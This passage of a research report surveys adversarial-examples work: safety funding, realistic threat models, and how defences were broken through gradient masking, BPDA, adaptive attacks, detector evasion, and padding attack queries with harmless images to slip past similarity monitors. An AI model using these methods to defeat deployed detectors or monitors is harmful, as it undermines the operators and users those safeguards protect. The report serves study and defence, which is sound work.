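All this made it normal to describe work on adversarial examples as safety research, without requiring researchers to form a view on alignment. A researcher who had read the 2021 agenda could work on robustness, call it safety with good reason, and never think about whether a capable system might pursue the wrong goal.

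### What safety-minded funders expected

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded research on adversarial examples under its programme on risks from advanced AI. It explained its thinking most fully when it recommended a $100,000 gift to Stanford University for the work of Florian Tramèr, a doctoral student, and his supervisor Dan Boneh. Open Philanthropy valued machine learning security because it examines how models perform in the worst case, which it considered a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises beyond tested cases. It also thought highly of Tramèr and described the gift as a small nudge, hoping that more money for subjects relevant to safety would move the field in a good direction.

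Open Philanthropy gave fewer reasons for its largest grant in this area. It recommended $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It used the same phrase for most of the others, including grants of $330,000 each to Dawn Song and David Wagner at Berkeley. Some of the money was for early-career researchers, including $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington, $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford, and $265,000 for Cihang Xie at Santa Cruz. Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon received $343,235, after an earlier grant in August 2021. Together with a few smaller awards and one to Zico Kolter, these grants come to about $4.2 million.

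The grants show that a safety funder considered this work useful for safety, but they are much weaker evidence that the work changed what researchers believed. Most of the money went to people who already studied robustness. Schmidt and Tsipras, for example, had co-written the 2017 paper on adversarial training with Mądry. A scientist can accept money for robustness research from a funder worried about advanced AI without sharing the worry, and none of the stated reasons for the grants required recipients to share it. The hope of moving the field comes closest to the claim that adversarial examples brought people to safety, but that hope concerned what the funding would do, and Open Philanthropy expected the Stanford gift to have only a small effect.

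### Whether the researchers followed

Several prominent researchers on adversarial examples later took jobs connected with AI safety. Carlini's case is the best documented, because he has written at length about what he thought and when.

In March 2025 Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he was going there to continue his research on adversarial machine learning. He wrote that DeepMind's leadership had made it increasingly difficult to publish work on security, and that he expected to have the most influence at a company training large models, where he could affect their design before release. He had also considered founding a security non-profit or becoming a professor. Safety was part of the decision, because he believed that people at Anthropic shared his safety concerns, but he didn't describe the move as a change of subject. He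 planned to stay for only a year before reconsidering.

Carlini's change of mind about AI risk was separate from his work on adversarial examples. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he had not been worried five years earlier. In 2019, at a dinner OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, an early language model, he first encountered a serious version of the idea that advanced models might lead to bad outcomes. He attended as Google's representative, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. OpenAI had presented adversarial examples as a way into AI safety two years before the dinner, but they had not persuaded Carlini, although as a researcher in the field he was about as likely as anyone to be persuaded by them.

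Carlini thinks an argument about capabilities would have persuaded him. It begins with the prediction that language models will become much more capable, then turns to what cheap and tireless systems would make possible, including mass surveillance, personalised fraud and the loss of many jobs. He draws on his own research later in the argument. He expects attackers to exploit the models that companies deploy, because researchers have made too little progress on defences. Jailbreaks are also one of his two reasons for doubting that future models will reliably refuse to help people do harm. Adversarial examples therefore shaped which risks Carlini takes seriously, but he doesn't credit them with making him worried in the first place.

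The timing fits this account. Carlini co-authored the 2021 agenda that listed alignment as one of four unsolved problems, but in 2022 or 2023 he still spent almost all his time on adversarial examples, data poisoning and similar attacks. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) told an audience of language model researchers that by the autumn of 2025 he spent about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. These included how well language models can automate hacking, and how to stop jailbreaks that might help someone build a biological weapon. Both are problems of misuse. He said he did not know how to do effective research on misalignment, where the system itself pursues harmful ends, and he had earlier introduced himself to alignment researchers as "probably one of the least knowledgeable people about alignment in this room". He considered the scenarios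 in which AI kills everyone unlikely, but urged researchers to answer them with scientific reasons instead of dismissing them.

Two of the researchers Open Philanthropy supported went on to safety positions at OpenAI. In 2023 Mądry became head of its Preparedness team, which was set up to assess catastrophic risks from the company's most capable models. Kolter, for whom Open Philanthropy had recommended $330,000 over three years, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee. Someone who has spent years testing how models fail under attack is a natural choice for either role. But we can't tell from these appointments why each man took the job, whether he would have ignored the risks had he worked on something else, or how common such moves are. Thousands of people have written papers on adversarial examples, and we know of these cases because the researchers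 are prominent. A survey of those thousands, or a comparison of how often they and similar researchers in other subjects later published on alignment, would be much better evidence.

Some of the contact between the two groups began on the safety side. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues thanked three co-authors of the 2013 paper, Goodfellow, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, for feedback or discussions. Sutskever and Zaremba were also founders of OpenAI, so they had another reason to be interested in safety. Steinhardt went from writing about AI accidents to studying attacks that a defender has not foreseen, and Open Philanthropy reimbursed him and three colleagues $2,351 for their technology costs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published Krakovna's *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (2017), a report on a machine learning conference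 that explained new attacks and defences. She thought that attacks were still ahead but that defences were starting to catch up. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists $2,539 for a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security under the heading of risks from advanced AI.

Adversarial examples thus gave safety researchers a subject they could discuss with other machine learning researchers and publish on in the field's main venues. This was useful and may be part of what Maxwell had noticed, but it is different from persuading uninterested people to care about safety.

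The evidence clearly supports the claim that a great many researchers worked on robustness and that some later applied what they had learned to the safety of language models. It gives little support to the stronger claim that adversarial examples led researchers to accept concerns about alignment. Carlini's account, the most detailed, counts against this stronger claim, although one person's history cannot show what happened across a whole field.

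Even if research on adversarial examples drew many people to safety, safety work did not dominate language model research by 2025. Carlini skimmed that year's papers at the Conference on Language Modeling and estimated that about 80% were about making the models better. Roughly 20% related to safety by a very generous count, and about 10% by a less generous one. The proportions were similar the year before. This was a quick count at one conference, and the share might have been even lower if nobody had studied adversarial examples.

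## The case that the research defended against attackers who do not exist

Many researchers who proposed defences said their work would better secure systems that companies were already deploying, which was a more immediate reason for it than AI safety. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty of these papers and concluded that the researchers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a particular security problem. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had helped to set up those games and disagreed in print with part of the paper.

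The complaint covered only papers that claimed a security benefit while limiting the attacker to small changes to an input. It did not cover the older work on spam and malware, or research that used small perturbations to study how networks work.

### Five levels of freedom

Anyone who claims to have made a system more secure needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five levels of freedom an attacker may have in choosing what to submit. They thought anyone who studies one of these levels for security reasons should be able to name at least one real situation that fits it.

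| Level | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a genuine input | An advertisement whose sound makes a voice assistant buy something |
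| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or does a certain job | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Attackers often don't need to hide the changes they make to an image. People watching an illegal stream of a boxing match are on the attacker's side, and they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already use similar tricks, such as filming a television screen. Someone who posts compromising pictures of another person to harass them can also make visible changes, as long as the victim is still clearly recognizable.

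The voice assistant is a weaker example, as Gilmer and colleagues admitted. The attacker has to avoid sounding suspicious only if somebody is listening and the device obeys without answering aloud. Otherwise, the attacker can use any noise that works. A thief alone with a stolen phone can likewise use any input that works. Spammers must deliver their advertisement, but they can compose it from scratch, even if it is a picture.

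Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make invisible changes to an input, and could not find one. In many cases a subtler attack would help, because the attacker could deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone noticed. But a defence against invisible changes does not stop an attacker from making a visible change or starting from a different input.

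### Stop signs and malware

Nearly all the defence papers used the same rules, although many did not state them and Gilmer and colleagues had to infer them from the experiments. The defender first commits to a model. The attacker then starts from a randomly chosen input and has to stay inside the norm ball around it. These rules come closest to the indistinguishable level, but a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change under the norm. Two altered images can also be the same distance from the original even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks obviously different.

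The papers' most common example was the stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction could design stickers that make a classifier misread the sign, but this takes expertise and might not work on the cars that pass. They could also knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Carmakers have to prepare for missing or misleading signs anyway, because signs blow over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and people wear T-shirts with road signs on them. A car that copes safely with a missing stop sign should usually cope with one that its classifier has missed, though a stop sign misread as a speed limit could be harder to handle.

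Stickers might stay in place longer than a bag would, which is a real advantage for the attacker. But blocking stickers does not help the defender much, since the attacker can still use a bag. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, who defend the norm ball, also conceded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, although the literature often repeated the attack on road signs.

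Malware is a better example in one respect, because its authors exist, make money and try to evade detectors. At least two defence papers used it, but they limited the attacker to changing a few of the features that the detector extracts from a malicious file. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware authors would observe such a limit, or start from a file drawn at random from a training set. Malware authors write the whole program, and it only has to run and do its damage. Some already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it, so every copy looks different. Companies that use statistical detectors often assume that a determined author can evade the detectors, and use them against known families of malware or to decide which files an expert should examine first.

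Other examples failed for similar reasons. A driver who wants to avoid traffic camera tickets can buy a spray meant to overexpose any photograph of the number plate. If the software misread an adversarial plate, the picture would at best go to a human reviewer.

### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check on any defence, which they called the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model errs on a fraction *e* of ordinary inputs, this takes 1/*e* attempts on average, or 20 at an error rate of 5%. A defence that raises the error rate to 13% cuts the average to about 8 and raises the chance of finding a mistake within ten attempts from 40% to 75%.

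These numbers are realistic. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training raised their large CIFAR-10 network's error on clean images from 4.8% to 12.7%. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues trained a smaller network with and without adversarial training and got errors of 17.4% and 6.9%. At those rates, an attacker needs fewer than 6 inputs against the adversarially trained network, compared with about 14 against the other.

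Some people attack models without any apparent knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that Twitter users had posted after fooling a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Some users had staged a scene, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume, but others had just photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone.

Goodfellow objected to this part of the argument, and the paper gives his view its own section. He thought that the number of errors a model makes usually matters less to its security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each original. Those images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but an attacker can easily find them, and an undefended model gets most of them wrong.

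Each side is right about a different kind of attacker. An attacker who can only try ordinary inputs will succeed more often against the adversarially trained network, because it is less accurate on them. But that network holds up better against an attacker who can compute gradients. Such an attacker can fool an ordinary network with almost any image, while the twenty-step attack fooled the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues on only 54% of images. The better choice of network therefore depends on how common each kind of attacker is. Goodfellow made this point and cited a comparison in which a defended model was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from the kind of attacker it was trained against.

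Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), turned this trade-off into a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it errs anyway, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then do equally well when

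$$(1-p)(1-A)+p = 1-A+z, \quad \text{or} \quad p=\frac{z}{A}$$

Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate on clean inputs and fails on every attack. If 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even if training it costs nothing extra. With the CIFAR-10 figures of Mądry and colleagues, attacks would have to make up at least 8.3% of all inputs to justify using the robust model. Both calculations assume that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones. The CIFAR-10 model failed on 54% of attacked images, which raises the threshold to about 15%.

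The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does as much damage as an ordinary mistake. If it does ten times as much, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1.7%. A bank might well accept that, but the maker of a photo album probably would not.

### A defence outside its norm ball

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a defence by Mądry and colleagues had survived many attempts to break it within its stated limit, which let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues tested it on the second of their five levels, where the attacker may make any change that leaves the digit readable. They changed only background pixels, defined as those more than two steps from any bright pixel. The altered pictures had cluttered backgrounds but plainly showed the original digits, and the model classified none of them correctly.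 A second attack, which drew a single line across the picture at a random angle, used no information about the model's internals and found an error after a median of six queries.

Nobody had claimed that the defence would withstand such changes. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defence's stated limits does not count as breaking it, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. A larger ε would not have helped, because a norm ball big enough to include the background changes would also contain pictures of other digits, for which the original label would be wrong.

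The usual reply is that resistance within the norm ball is necessary for resisting real attackers, but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues, who included Goodfellow and Mądry, called the norm-ball threat model "highly limited" and agreed that it does not match real threats. But they thought a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. An attacker who may change an image in any way that keeps its content can also make tiny changes, so a model must resist those to resist the attacker. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) goes further and calls this kind of robustness "the bedrock" for the other kinds.

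The logic is sound when the attacker can make every change in the norm ball, but often the attacker can't. A person who puts stickers on a sign does not control each pixel that a passing camera records, and a malware author cannot change a file freely without breaking it. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* acknowledges the complaint that this threat model is too strict on the attacker in forbidding large changes and too generous in assuming complete control over the input. Against attackers without that control, a model could fail inside the norm ball and still be safe enough.

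Meeting a necessary condition is a useful first goal only if the methods that achieve it also help with the rest of the problem. Gilmer and colleagues reported that the best solutions so far amounted to training directly on the norm-ball measure and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack, and their MNIST test is a clear example.

A better argument for the norm ball is the lack of an alternative, since both sides accept that no formula can determine whether a change has preserved a picture's content. Gilmer and colleagues suggested a partial substitute. Researchers could collect many kinds of harmless change, such as lines, rotations and cluttered backgrounds, keep some of them out of training, and test the finished model on those. This would measure whether a defence copes with changes its designers had not prepared it for, though it would not guarantee anything about the worst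 case.

### What attackers do in practice

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from imagined scenarios and called their examples sketches. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues had better access to the facts because several of them worked at Meta and at security companies.

Facebook's defense against spam has four layers, the last of which is a classifier that looks at a post and accepts or rejects it. Academic papers usually consider only that classifier. The other layers check whether a program rather than a person is acting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer's account, for example by acting unusually fast. A spammer who sends hundreds of slightly different images to learn how the classifier responds is likely to trigger the check for automation. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught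 them, so they learn little from each failure.

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The criminals blurred the logo of the company they were imitating on 23 pages, cropped images on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. They also stretched logos and misspelt words such as "password". Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images. None of the 100 pages looked like the product of a gradient calculation.

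The researchers admitted that they could not be certain, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. The sample also contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A good gradient attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The records therefore cannot rule out gradient attacks, but they do show that simple methods are common and at least partly effective, which already gives criminals little reason to learn harder ones.

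A 2021 competition gives some idea of how much effort evasion takes. Entrants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would not flag them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on all seventy combinations of page and detector. The winning team used the fewest queries, 320, and relied on detailed knowledge of web pages. But its two members took until the last day of the six-week contest, while one person working alone had finished by the twelfth day with 608 queries. Research papers often measure an attack's difficulty in queries, but most of the effort here was skilled labour, which a query count leaves out.

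Research in the same period was quite different from this practice. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used images in their experiments, only 20% used real machine learning systems, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

### How much access attackers have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. They found that the conditions for each of the six well-known kinds of attack they considered, including evasion, poisoning and model theft, occur in practice, so in that sense the attackers do exist.

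But the researchers also found that academic papers were "too generous" to the attacker. Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box attack. These figures measure only access, not whether an attack would succeed or anyone would want to try.

Companies also tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 37% allowed none, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Of the eleven black-box attacks that the researchers compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and fewer than 5% of respondents had set a limit in that range. But those attacks also work where the limit is higher or absent, as it was for about 24% of respondents, so the mismatch is smaller than the 5% figure suggests. The survey is also less reliable because the researchers recruited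 through social media and personal contacts, and many people skipped some of the questions.

Eykholt and colleagues believe that this generosity has held back defences. Kevin Eykholt had worked on the altered stop signs of 2017, but by 2024 he and his co-authors were complaining that reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect and seldom ask whether an attack could happen. They criticised a 2023 paper about hospital staff who look at patients' records without permission. In the paper's attack, a nurse or doctor fools the software that watches for suspicious access by making a series of other requests as cover. This requires knowledge of the software's internals, which a nurse would not normally have, and of many of the roughly 82,000 accesses that the hospital records each week. Eykholt and colleagues estimated that a physician would see about 140 of them. Someone in the IT department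 might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the software altogether.

They also tested a defence that does not change the model. Most attacks send a series of nearly identical images, so a monitor can compare each new query with the last 50 and raise an alarm when two are too similar. In 100 attempts on an adversarially trained network, three simple monitors caught between 76 and 94, depending on the attack and the monitor. On an ordinary network, the monitors caught between 51 and 83, and the attack often succeeded at the first step, before the monitor had anything to compare. This result also supports using robust models, which can slow an attacker down long enough for another defence to work.

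Attackers can get round such monitors by sending harmless images between the steps of the attack. When they sent enough, they succeeded almost every time, but they needed many more queries and had to guess how far back the monitor checked. A monitor also can't detect the steps of an attack if the attacker runs them on a copy of the model, or builds a substitute and relies on the attack transferring to the real model.

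Defence researchers assume a fully informed attacker. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse is not necessarily true. Companies also fail to keep their systems secret. For example, a badly configured server at Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, exposed the company's source code and security credentials to anyone who looked. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to test defences against informed attackers, but it does not justify limiting those attackers to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, or ignoring every safeguard outside the model.

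### Attacks on deployed classifiers

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since a successful evasion may never come to light. Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that people had described as real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Several were academic demonstrations, or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the company concerned.

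The clearest crime among them was a fraud against the Chinese tax system, which used face recognition to check who was issuing invoices. The fraudsters took high-definition photographs of other people, animated them with a deepfake app, and used a modified phone to feed the video to the recognition software in place of the camera's picture. They obtained $77 million. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the system also appears to have let them try as often as they liked.

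Resistance to small perturbations would not have stopped this fraud. The software arguably gave the right answer, since the pictures showed the person whose identity the fraudsters had stolen. Raff and colleagues thought fingerprints, or registration in person, would have been a better safeguard.

They did find one case in which a robust model was among the few workable remedies. The antivirus program Cylance used machine learning together with a list of harmless software. Outsiders reverse-engineered the product to find the list, added text from it to malicious files, and got the files accepted. Spammers had used the same trick by adding innocent words to their messages. Antivirus companies cannot easily prevent it by restricting access, because they sell their products to anyone.

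Raff and colleagues concluded that most companies do not currently need robust models, but they made exceptions for governments, banks and firms that supply models to many others. They also expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in. This forecast is a fair reply to anyone who takes the small number of known attacks as proof that the research was pointless, but a company that accepts it should prepare for the attackers it is likely to face. In a talk, Carlini (2021) similarly urged researchers to use realistic threat models and attack real systems such as content filters, ad blockers and malware detectors. He wrote in his slides that norm-limited perturbations "don't matter" for malware.

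### An unsolved problem or a threat

Catherine Olsson, then a researcher at Google Brain, defended the work differently in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). She distinguished unsolved research problems from dangers that somebody faces. Small perturbations can be an important unsolved problem even if they don't endanger anyone. She thought that machine learning experts usually understood this but that journalists and policy makers often missed it. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini makes the same distinction about his photograph of a cat that a network labels guacamole. He calls it "not a real threat" but a sign of something fundamental about how the models behave.

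The research had value even if no criminal ever exploits the flaw it found, because a network that changes its answer in response to an invisible pattern has not learned what its designers hoped. Gilmer and colleagues accepted this and advised researchers to present such work as a contribution to machine learning. Goodfellow added a footnote defending the study of small perturbations as basic research that might later help with security.

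It does not justify the papers that claimed to improve security, and the confusion extended to people in the field. Gilmer and colleagues quoted defence papers that called small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications", or said that they "pose a great security danger" to commercial systems. One reader of Olsson's post suspected that some researchers knew better but thought they had to write this way to get their papers accepted. If so, the security claims were partly convention. A reader who believed them might still have accepted a less accurate model in return for protection against an attack that nobody was making.

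### A contest without norm balls

Olsson, Carlini and Goodfellow also tried to change the rules. In September 2018, two months after the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image they liked. Its co-authors included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI.

The contest set an easy task, telling birds from bicycles. Attackers were not limited to small changes to labelled images, so a panel of people would judge every attack. An attacker won if the model confidently called an image a bicycle when all the judges agreed that it clearly showed a bird, or the other way round. The model could decline to answer when it was unsure, but it had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Defenders had to publish their code and their trained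 models. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and the other half would go to attackers. A defence lost if it made a single confident mistake, which is a much harder test than a robust accuracy of 75%.

Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) invited entries for a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixels, and the third shifted and rotated the image. On the scoreboard in the project's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an ordinary network that Google had trained scored 92.2% against shifts and rotations, but only 1.6% and 4.0% against the pixel attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100% against all three attacks on the 80% of images where it was most confident.

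The organisers announced that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The same announcement was still on the project's page in November 2025, almost six years later. The perfect score is therefore little evidence of how the entry would do against unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues had expected many entries to do well against the fixed attacks and fail against new ones.

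Other organisers did drop the requirement that changes be small. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) used 15,000 photographs and scored the submitted images by fixed measures in its first two stages, which avoided some of the work of judging them by eye. The project page for the bird-or-bicycle contest gives no reason for the delay, but the money and labour required are a plausible one. A researcher can compute robust accuracy alone, whereas the contest needed a prize fund, a review board to choose the defences worth attacking, and people to look at every image an attacker submitted.

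## The case that the field could not tell working defences from broken ones

Norm balls may be a poor model of real attackers, but they should at least have made it easy to test whether a defence works. A researcher needs only some labelled images and an attack, not judges or a prize fund. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini explained that he had expected testing to be simple because a researcher only has to follow the gradient. Ordinary software is much harder to check, because nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled C++ program and people have to look for its bugs one by one.

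By March 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Typically the designers had taken a failed attack as evidence of robustness. But an attack can fail even when a different one would easily find adversarial examples.

### How a defence can hide its errors

The most common reason a broken defence appears to work is gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines this as any defence that makes the gradient useless to an attack, for example because it is too small, too noisy or in the wrong direction. The adversarial examples are still inside the norm ball, but the attack no longer finds them.

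The linear model from the start of this report shows how this happens. It has 3,072 inputs, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means the correct class, and the example image scores 0.9. At ε = 8/255, the fast gradient sign method lowers the score by 0.9638, to −0.0638, so the model misclassifies the image.

Suppose that a defender now rounds the score *s*(*x*) to four decimal places before the model uses it:

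$$\tilde{s}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left(10^4\, s(x)\right)}{10^4}$$

As the input changes, the rounded score moves in tiny steps, like a staircase. Each step is flat, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. The attack computes

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$$

and returns the original image. PGD does no better. It may start from a random point in the norm ball, but that typically changes the score by only about 0.01, and PGD then stays where it is. A researcher who relied on these attacks would report that the defence had lost almost no accuracy under attack.

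Yet rounding changes almost none of the model's answers. The perturbation that fooled the original model still lowers the score to −0.0638, and the model is still wrong.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient, then put it back to check that the altered image works. An attacker who can only send queries can change a single input by 8/255 and watch the score, which moves by about 0.0003, or three rounding steps. After doing this for every input, they know the sign of every weight and can build the full attack. An attacker can also train a similar model without rounding, compute the perturbation on that model, and use it against the original.

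Gradient masking can distort estimates of robustness as well as make attacks fail. CLEVER, for example, uses gradients to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool a model. The 2018 paper "Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size" used a staircase function to show that flat regions can make a fragile model look safe by this measure.

### Three rounds of broken defences

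Some early defences tried only to detect and reject adversarial examples, not to classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten such detectors from seven papers published over the previous year. They evaded all ten by choosing a loss function suited to each detector, so that the attack fooled both the detector and the classifier. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. The detectors relied on features that their designers thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples, but an attacker could make examples without those features.

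In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but offered no mathematical proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for a kind of gradient masking. They distinguished three types and developed ways to overcome each.

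One of their techniques, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), replaces a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the attack's direction, but keeps the real step when testing the result. Leaving out the rounding in the example above is a special case of this. If a defence changes each image at random, the gradient also changes from run to run. An attacker can average it over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation.

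These results persuaded researchers that they needed to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They wanted to know whether the defences had improved as a result.

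In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr et al. (2020) selected thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The sample was not random, since they chose defences that illustrated different ideas and skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as another, so we can't conclude that every defence of the period was broken. But they chose the defences before seeing which attacks worked, and thirteen failures out of thirteen are hard to attribute to bad luck. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, noted that all but three of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, so ten teams had tried to break their own defence and failed.

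One of the defences, *k*-Winners Take All, masked gradients on purpose. At each layer, it keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest and make the network's output jump. Its designers argued that this would stop gradient attacks, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. They smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, and their attack using this average reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done far better, so adding the defence had made the network easier to attack.

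Another defence masked gradients by accident. It applied the function log(exp(*y*)) to the model's scores, which in theory returns *y* unchanged. In practice, a computer's limited precision makes the function's gradients unstable, and removing the function broke the defence.

Some defences failed for reasons other than the gradient. The Odds are Odd proposed a detector that added noise to each image and measured how the scores changed, on the assumption that adversarial examples would be more sensitive to noise than ordinary images. Standard attacks do produce unusual images. PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images so close to the boundary between classes that a little noise pushes them back across it. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by altering the input until its scores matched those of a genuine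 image from another class. The Odds are Odd had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught 17% of these images in one version and 10% in another. After Tramèr's team also made the images withstand noise, the detector caught none, though it flagged some ordinary images by mistake.

In a third case, the classifier was so random that it misclassified an unmodified image 5–10% of the time. An attacker with no skill could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

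Tramèr and colleagues used only techniques that were already well known, so the researchers who proposed the defences could have run the same attacks. Carlini was most worried that these researchers knew about gradient masking and argued at length that their results did not depend on it, when, he wrote, all of them did.

Part of the problem was that researchers had come to treat a list of warning signs of gradient masking as a test for it. One sign is that an attack with many steps may do worse than an attack with one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that checking for five such signs had become a standard way to rule out masking, although a defence can mask gradients without showing them.

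Designers can overestimate a model's robustness even when every part of it is differentiable, meaning that an attacker can compute a gradient through it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes such models, each made by placing an extra network in front of a classifier. They kept 80–90% accuracy under a standard PGD attack, but a better attack could break them completely. Carlini's rule that a researcher only has to make sure the model is differentiable and then follow the gradient is therefore too simple, because the gradient also has to lead to inputs that fool the model.

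### The defence that one character broke

Carlini described this history to alignment researchers in Vienna in July 2024. The organisers' page, *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024), and their write-up, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), both date the workshop to 21 July, though the page lists the recording of his talk under 20 July. The workshop had 129 participants, according to the write-up.

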